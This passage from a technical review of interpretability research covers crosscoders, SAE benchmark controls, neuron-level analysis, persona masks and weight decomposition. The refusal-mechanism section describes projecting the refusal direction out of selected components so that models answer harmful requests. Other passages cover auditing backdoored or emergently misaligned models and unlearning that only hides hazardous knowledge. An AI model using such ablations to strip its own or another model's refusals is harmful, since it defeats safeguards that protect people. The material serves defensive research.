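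The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into two features, one for each model. The crosscoder's penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two directions. A shared feature with activation *z* and directions of length 1 therefore has a penalty of λ*z*(1 + 1). Two separate features have the same total penalty, λ*z* + λ*z*, so training does not favor keeping the concept in one feature. Minder and colleagues found "chat-only" and "base-only" features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

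Their test for such artefacts, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They distinguish shrinkage from decoupling by applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction.

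On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the standard penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features. Most of them failed this test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length directly, and it limits how many features can be active, so splitting a shared concept into two features uses up two of those places.

The researchers also added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own next-token predictions. They ranked the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features by direction length. The top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the same ranking did not identify the important features.

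Even the better crosscoder misses a good deal. Over full responses, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The method also can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and made each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always predicting the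 average.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counted as found if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

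The uneven frequencies partly explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is so poor. Under the distribution used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The features TopK misses therefore have little effect on average reconstruction, though they could matter a great deal to a researcher looking for a rare behaviour. But frequency can't explain why three designs reconstructed the activations fairly well from the wrong directions when all features were equally common.

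The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts. On a second synthetic benchmark, whose features were related, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Using real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the standard tests measure what an SAE has learned, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these versions.

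In tests on BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features, the best random versions scored close to the ordinary SAE. The best random score for interpretability was 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. For causal editing, which tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a subject without changing others, the best random score was 0.73, against 0.72. These best scores were picked separately for each measure, and no single random version matched the ordinary SAE on all of them.

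| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed directions, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed directions, random but matched to the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

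The soft-frozen directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point *r* has turned by 37 degrees and equals 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *u* can be any direction at right angles to *r*. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to *r*. Training can therefore point *u* at almost any real feature and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a constrained direction has a negligible chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but an approximate match can still be useful. The causal editing score also fell from 0.728 to 0.681 as the researchers reduced the directions' freedom to move, and to 0.562 when the directions couldn't move.

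The versions with fixed directions still had normally trained encoders, so they weren't fully random either. Labels and probing depend only on the code the encoder produces. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Random dictionaries score close to trained ones partly because some of the tests are weak. On causal editing, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs barely worked on this test, so random dictionaries can easily match them.

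*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and gives more reason to distrust the metrics. Two of the benchmark's six measures could fall as an SAE trained for longer. On the basic probing test with one feature, differences below about 0.035 between single runs could be noise. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing against known features, and the random versions came closest on those two measures.

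The metrics are therefore only part of the problem. Three of the four SAE designs also failed the experiment with known features, which did not rely on those metrics. One ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, out of an eventual 0.86, after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs in general, and they recommend training the random versions alongside any new design.

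### Models with random weights

Another control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the interpretability scores overlapped with those for the trained model, while smaller models showed a clearer difference. When the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, scores fell almost to chance.

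A random transformer can't have learned any concepts, but it still receives the same embedding each time a word appears. An SAE can therefore find features that respond reliably to particular words, and a labelling model can describe them accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

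The interpretability score does not measure this difference, because the description "the word 'design'" is as easy to verify as "an apology that shifts the blame", and often easier. A forum comment, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays a similar response from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling method.

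Another check is to retrain the SAE from different random starting values and see whether it learns the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 also scored highly but did not reappear from one training run to the next.

### Predicting which features steer

Two features can have nearly identical labels but different effects. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

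The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connected to features for the hexadecimal codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

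They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features using different information. A score of 0 means it always put the correct feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
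| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Judging features by the text that activates them, the usual basis for their labels, was hardly better than guessing. The researchers chose features within each group that looked alike, so labels will probably do better on an ordinary mix. Ten groups are also too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary. But the same problem arises whenever a search for "refusal", for example, returns several plausible features. Connections can narrow the list, but researchers still need to steer with each remaining candidate to find out which ones have an effect.

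### One code for a whole turn

An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token produces 32,000 feature activations for a 250-token response. Many describe individual words or punctuation, while persona and style are usually spread across the response. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the model's activations over a full user or assistant turn and trained an SAE on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active features, whatever its length.

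In one example, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's main features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged list of features a more complete description of a turn than the ordinary SAE's strongest features in 79.7% of comparisons. The summary in Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives this figure as 77%. The ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten, with 95% accuracy compared with 74% for the turn-averaged features, because they often identify specific words.

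The judge's preference depends on how researchers question it. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the format, its choices were close to random. Averaging also loses the detail of individual tokens. When applied to single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE made larger errors than predicting zero every time. It is therefore better suited to traits that run through a response than to decisions the model makes at one position, and refusal may be such a decision. Averaging also does nothing to separate style from topic, because both are spread across a turn.

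### Features that disappear when the wording changes

If a feature represents a meaning, it should stay active when someone expresses the same meaning in other words. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, using texts and their paraphrases. Common features nearly always stayed active. How often rare features did so depended mainly on *k*, the number of features the SAE may keep active. The rate for rare features fell from 64.5% at *k* = 32 to 49.7% at *k* = 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

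Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so a researcher who chose *k* by reconstruction error alone would have picked the less reliable dictionary. At higher *k*, the last features selected and the first ones rejected have closer scores, so a small change in the activation can reverse their order. Among active features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

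Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points, from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The rate rose by 1.7 points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

The absolute rates may be misleading, because the researchers averaged each text's activations before applying an SAE trained to reconstruct single-token activations. Der and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE reconstructs such averages with about twice its usual relative error. Some rare features should also disappear under paraphrase. For example, a feature for "regrettably" should switch off when the word is changed to "sorry", so a better test for style changes the topic and keeps the manner of writing the same.

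## Working with the model's own neurons and attention heads

SAE features come from a separate network, which may misrepresent the language model. Neurons and attention heads are already part of the model, so researchers can study them without training an SAE or accepting its reconstruction error.

Researchers nevertheless turned away from neurons, because many are polysemantic, responding to inputs with no obvious connection. One well-known neuron in a vision network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation. Early attempts to label neurons in language models also went badly. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of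 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He thinks many apparent mixtures grew out of one original function. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Under a broad enough definition, almost any neuron would count as having one job.

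In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already argued for working with neurons, using evidence that depends less on labels. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

### What one neuron adds

In many current models, an MLP neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up reading. Each is a dot product with a learned vector. A function called SiLU leaves large positive gate readings nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron's activation *a* is the product of the two:

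*a* = SiLU(gate) × up

The model multiplies *a* by the neuron's output vector *w* and adds the result to the residual stream. This vector is one column of the MLP's last matrix and is the same for every token. If the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7*w*. If the up reading is −2 instead, it adds −5.7*w*. With a gate reading of −3, the neuron adds only about −0.28*w* for an up reading of 2 and 0.28*w* for an up reading of −2. Positive and negative activations can have different meanings, which is why Cammarata counts poles.

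A neuron resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. An attention head is more complex because its output can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, so it can add quite different content on different tokens.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these output vectors to re-examine three objections to neurons. They interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses a Jacobian averaged over many token positions to translate an intermediate activation into the vocabulary tokens it represents. Anthropic notes that noise from some positions corrupts the average.

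The first objection to working with neurons is that a single neuron can activate on unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

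When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is evidence against another objection, that neurons in different layers may not be comparable because representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap also examined the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

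A method that produces vocabulary tokens suits names and facts. But no single word corresponds to a habit of flattering the user, so the 1% figure may not apply to neurons that contribute to persona or style.

### Detecting, steering and comparing models

The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports practical tests on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

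Steering with a neuron's output vector *w* tests only the effect of what the neuron adds. It bypasses the gate, so success does not show that the neuron is active when the behaviour occurs naturally. Using the neuron's activation to detect the behaviour tests this, but not the effect of its output. A neuron "for" refusal should pass both tests, and ablating it should reduce refusals on ordinary harmful requests.

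Neurons also make it easy to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because every neuron in the base model has a counterpart in the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder has to learn a shared dictionary, and its sparsity penalty can make shared features look new. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons directly in models with three kinds of trained behaviour:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples
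- subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

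### How many neurons a token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert is active for every token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%.

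They also traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare tornado mode. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which other models used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text. When a model simulated strong activations from the description alone, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

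Random text makes the 95% easier to achieve. A description such as "Colorado" will separate most relevant passages from random ones even if the neuron also responds to Utah. The simulation is a stricter test because it requires predictions for each token and measures their effect on the model.

Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, which are needed to support any claim that neurons are special units. Good descriptions alone cannot support that claim, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored almost as well for interpretability as a trained one. If random directions had equally few modes and equally predictive descriptions, the method would be finding regularities in the text or the activations that any direction could show.

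The figure of 92.2% comes from one model and leaves out the shared expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 models. With the shared expert included, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within that limit. In the four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

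| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, an explanation of one token in the largest model could involve 286,000 of them, and researchers studying refusal would need to find the few that affect it.

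Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour, because a model could lose much of its ability to refuse while its predictions on ordinary text barely changed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern about the choice of prompts, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet.

### Is the refusal direction sparse?

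In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model supply its refusal direction. They treated the entire attention output or MLP output of a layer as one component, so each component combines many attention heads or thousands of neurons. Some studies of style work with single attention heads instead.

They computed the refusal direction *r* as a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, and chose the layer where projecting it out of the residual stream was most effective at making the model answer harmful requests. They then projected *r* out of the outputs of earlier components instead, and looked for a small set that would have nearly the same effect:

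1. Begin with all the components before the chosen layer, and repeatedly drop the one that contributes least to reducing the activation's extent along *r*. Stop before the reduction falls below 95% of its original size.
2. Continue dropping components according to behaviour. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful answer. Stop when dropping any other component would lower it by more than five percentage points.
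3. Test the final set on new prompts, then test the excluded components alone.

| Model | Components selected | Share of full effect retained | Attack success rate using only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 (37.9%) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28.2%) | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 100.5% | 17.8% |

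The 10 to 13 components are 28 to 48% of those available, which is a large share to call "sparse". The selection is also less selective than those percentages suggest, because in every model it includes all the MLPs in the last five to eight layers before the intervention. The result could equally mean that refusal depends on most of the later MLPs and a few attention layers.

The excluded components can contribute substantially to *r* even when intervening on them gives poor results. The selected components account for only 50 to 63% of *r*, and the rest comes from elsewhere. Suppose a harmful prompt produces an extent of 10 along *r*, with 6 from the selected components and 4 from the excluded ones, and the model refuses whenever the extent is above 5. Removing the selected components' contribution leaves 4, so the model complies, but removing the excluded components' contribution leaves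 6, so it still refuses. The excluded components therefore seem irrelevant, even though they supply 40% of the extent.

When Siu and colleagues varied the stopping rules and the order in which they broke ties, a core of 8 to 12 components remained, so the search result is fairly stable. Other sets might work equally well, and Siu and colleagues claim only that theirs are sufficient.

Limiting the intervention can still reduce the damage to a model's other abilities. In Phi-4-Mini, removing *r* from every earlier component lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 22.4 percentage points and on grade-school maths problems by 28.1. Removing only part of *r* from only the selected components reduced these losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points. The differences were much smaller in the other three models.

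The paper also claims that *r* is sparse in its individual entries. The largest 51 to 54% of them account for 95% of its squared length, and steering with only these entries retained 86 to 99% of the full effect. Siu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that refusal is aligned with particular dimensions of the residual stream. But a random vector with normally distributed entries is almost as concentrated, with its largest 55% holding 95% of the squared length.

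As a control, they rotated *r* at random, left the activations unchanged, and found attack success rates of only 0.6 to 11.2%. This does not settle the matter, because a randomly rotated *r* is a random direction, and removing one should leave refusal mostly intact whether or not some entries are missing.

### Masks that produce a persona

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, worked with individual weights. They produced a persona by setting many of a model's weights to zero, typically 60%, and leaving the others unchanged. The list of weights to keep is called a mask. Their basic method needs no training:

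1. Run the model on questions and answers that fit the persona, and record the average size of each input to every weight matrix, ignoring its sign.
2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input.
3. In each row of the matrix, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.

For example, a row might have weights of 0.5, −2, 1 and 0.1, with average input sizes of 4, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each weight's absolute value by its input size gives scores of 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.3. Keeping half the weights means keeping the first and third, even though the second is the largest in absolute value. For opposed personas, a contrastive version scores weights by how much their inputs differ between the two personas.

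The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding a persona vector leaves the weights intact, while a mask creates a much sparser model whose fluency, knowledge or reasoning may suffer. Ye and colleagues found little loss on MMLU, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 37.8% to 36.2% at worst. But random guessing on this four-choice test would score 25%, so the original score left little room to detect damage.

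On a two-choice test of power-seeking, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% with a prompt, 45.5% with retrieved examples, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 50%, so the best mask had a modest effect and the prompt was a weak baseline. The role-playing results probably contain an error, because the prompt baselines for two different Llama models have identical scores on all five tests.

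None of these comparisons shows how much of the change comes from pruning in general. Testing that would require a mask that removes the same number of weights, chosen either at random or using ordinary text. Masks for opposite types on the Myers–Briggs personality test differed by about 1% on average, so nearly all the deleted weights were the same. At layer 25 of Llama-2-13B, activations under the masks for INFJ and INFP, two neighbouring types, had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to each other but 0.44 to those of the unmasked model, so most of the change from the original model was common to both masks.

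To find where the persona comes from, Ye and colleagues applied an INFP mask to Llama-3-8B, which originally behaved as an ENFJ, and restored one weight matrix at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little. Restoring one MLP matrix in layer 3 moved the answers back towards the original J, from 15 P and 4 J to 6 P and 13 J. They conclude that such matrices are part of a causal pathway for the persona.

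The same restoration also shifted the answers in ways this explanation does not predict. INFP and ENFJ share the letters N (intuition) and F (feeling), yet N's lead over S (sensing) fell from 16–4 to 12–8, and F's lead over T (thinking) fell from 17–3 to 11–9. If the original model only weakly preferred N and F, the restoration could have returned the model to its original behaviour. Another possibility is that restoring one matrix in a heavily pruned model disrupts personality answers generally.

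A mask that produces a persona is evidence that masking can control the persona, but it does not show that the full model uses the weights the mask keeps when someone asks it to adopt that persona. A more direct test would be to delete from the full model only the roughly 1% of weights that distinguish the introvert mask from the extravert one, then prompt it to answer as an introvert. The full model would appear to depend on those weights for introversion if deleting them removed introversion but left other personas intact, and deleting the same number of random weights had no such effect.

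## Decomposing the weights

Ye and colleagues' masks keep or delete single weights, but there is little reason to expect a single weight to have its own function. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, with the aim that each has one identifiable function. Each simpler matrix can span many neurons or several attention heads.

The case for decomposing the weights is that they carry out the model's computation, while activations are its results. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that methods which decompose activations fit a separate network with a different form from the model's own layers. This makes it hard for researchers to translate their findings into precise changes to the weights, or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text. Removing a piece of a weight matrix edits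 the model directly.

Any matrix has infinitely many splits. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one with four properties:

- The pieces sum to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few of the pieces for any one input.
- Removing the other pieces, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

### Two ways to split one matrix

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v*. It multiplies *u* by the dot product of *v* and the input, so its output always lies along *u* and depends only on the input's component along *v*.

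The matrix diag(2, 3) doubles the first number of its input and triples the second. It can be split into A = diag(2, 0) and B = diag(0, 3). It can also be split into C, which reads along (1, 1) and writes (1, 1.5), and D, which reads along (1, −1) and writes (1, −1.5). The rows of C are (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), and the rows of D are (1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5), so C and D also sum to diag(2, 3).

| Input | A gives | B gives | C gives | D gives | Correct output |
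|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1.5) | (−1, 1.5) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

For the input (1, 0), A is enough, and removing all or part of B doesn't change the output. The same input needs both C and D, because C alone gives (1, 1.5). But if the model only receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), then C and D are the better split, since each input needs just one of them. The right split depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so a decomposition made on ordinary web text may not suit a model's handling of harmful requests.

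The third property rules out pieces that only cancel each other. Suppose someone adds two more pieces to A and B, one that turns (1, 0) into (0, 5) and one that turns it into (0, −5). The four pieces still sum to diag(2, 3), and removing both additions leaves the correct output, (2, 0). A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would miss the problem, but removing only one of the two additions changes the output to (2, 5) or (2, −5).

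### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from 2025, was the first method of this kind. Each of its components took as much memory as the whole model. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, kept the top *k*, and trained their sum to reproduce the model's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, aimed for the same properties with rank-one pieces called subcomponents. It trained a network to predict which ones mattered for an input and tested the predictions by randomly removing subcomponents. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one that was active only on "Woods" made the model much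 less likely to predict "golf", with little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when prompted for golf's most famous athlete.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, builds on SPD. It writes each weight matrix as:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for concepts in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact. Training then repeats these steps:

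1. Run the original model on some text and record the activations entering each matrix.
2. Feed them to a second network, the causal importance function. For every subcomponent and every token, it outputs a number *g* from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the subcomponent must stay and 0 means that removing it should make no difference.
3. Choose a number *r* from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent and multiply the subcomponent by the mask *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The remainder always has a *g* of 0.
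4. Run the masked model and measure how far its next-token predictions differ from the original's. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the loss.

The loss has five terms, including two that measure the KL divergence under different masks, one with random values of *r* and one with values an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. A third term penalises the total importance, so that few subcomponents are needed. A fourth penalises the size of the remainder Δ, because an exact sum means little if Δ makes up most of it.

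The fifth term encourages simplicity by penalising subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the total-importance penalty does not favour separating them. If a subcomponent is fully important on *s* tokens, its frequency term is proportional to *s* × log₂(1 + *s*). One subcomponent that is important on eight tokens adds 25.4, while two subcomponents, each important on four tokens, add 18.6 in total.

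### Why the adversary matters

Random removals are an easy test because their errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel exactly when all 100 are present, and random masks typically leave an error of about 0.29. An adversary that keeps every upward shift and removes every downward one produces an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without an adversary, an adversary could later find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

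An adversary can also be too strict. Small interference of this kind is normal under superposition, and few researchers would want to call all 100 subcomponents important because of it. For evaluation, the adversary has to use the same values of *r* for every text in a batch, so that it can't adapt to the noise in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues have no definite answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest considering which removals a researcher might realistically make.

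The causal importance function, which VPD uses to determine when each of its simple pieces matters, is itself hard to interpret. In the main experiment it is an eight-layer transformer that nobody has decomposed. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it was used to explain.

### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. The average token needed 205 of them.

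To measure what the decomposition loses, they compared the masked model's loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in its training.

| Version | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

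The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore leave out much of what the model learned later, even though 2.94 is numerically close to 2.71.

The adversary does more damage the longer it searches. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so removing certain combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can make the model's predictions worse than guessing evenly. Bushnaq and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

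#### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using a few active features. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. However, the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to match activations layer by layer. When both had the same objective, the best transcoders did better than VPD in the setting they had trained for. One version increased the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

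The transcoders did much worse when tested in a different setting from the one they were trained in. Among those trained on the original model's activations, the best version increased the loss by only 0.18 when given those activations. When each transcoder instead received the slightly wrong output of the ones before it, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. With VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors rather than to reproduce what each MLP does.

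VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs. If it divided one mechanism into many narrow pieces, random or adversarial masks would switch several of them on together and spoil the output. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold, while transcoders used nearly all their features.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. When a smaller decomposition was compared with a larger one, 57% of the smaller one's parts had more than one match for a transcoder, and 2.7% did for VPD. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the vectors that the parts write. But when the researchers ran VPD again with a different random seed, the most similar written vectors had an average cosine of only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match, which would keep the 2.7% low whether or not VPD splits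 features.

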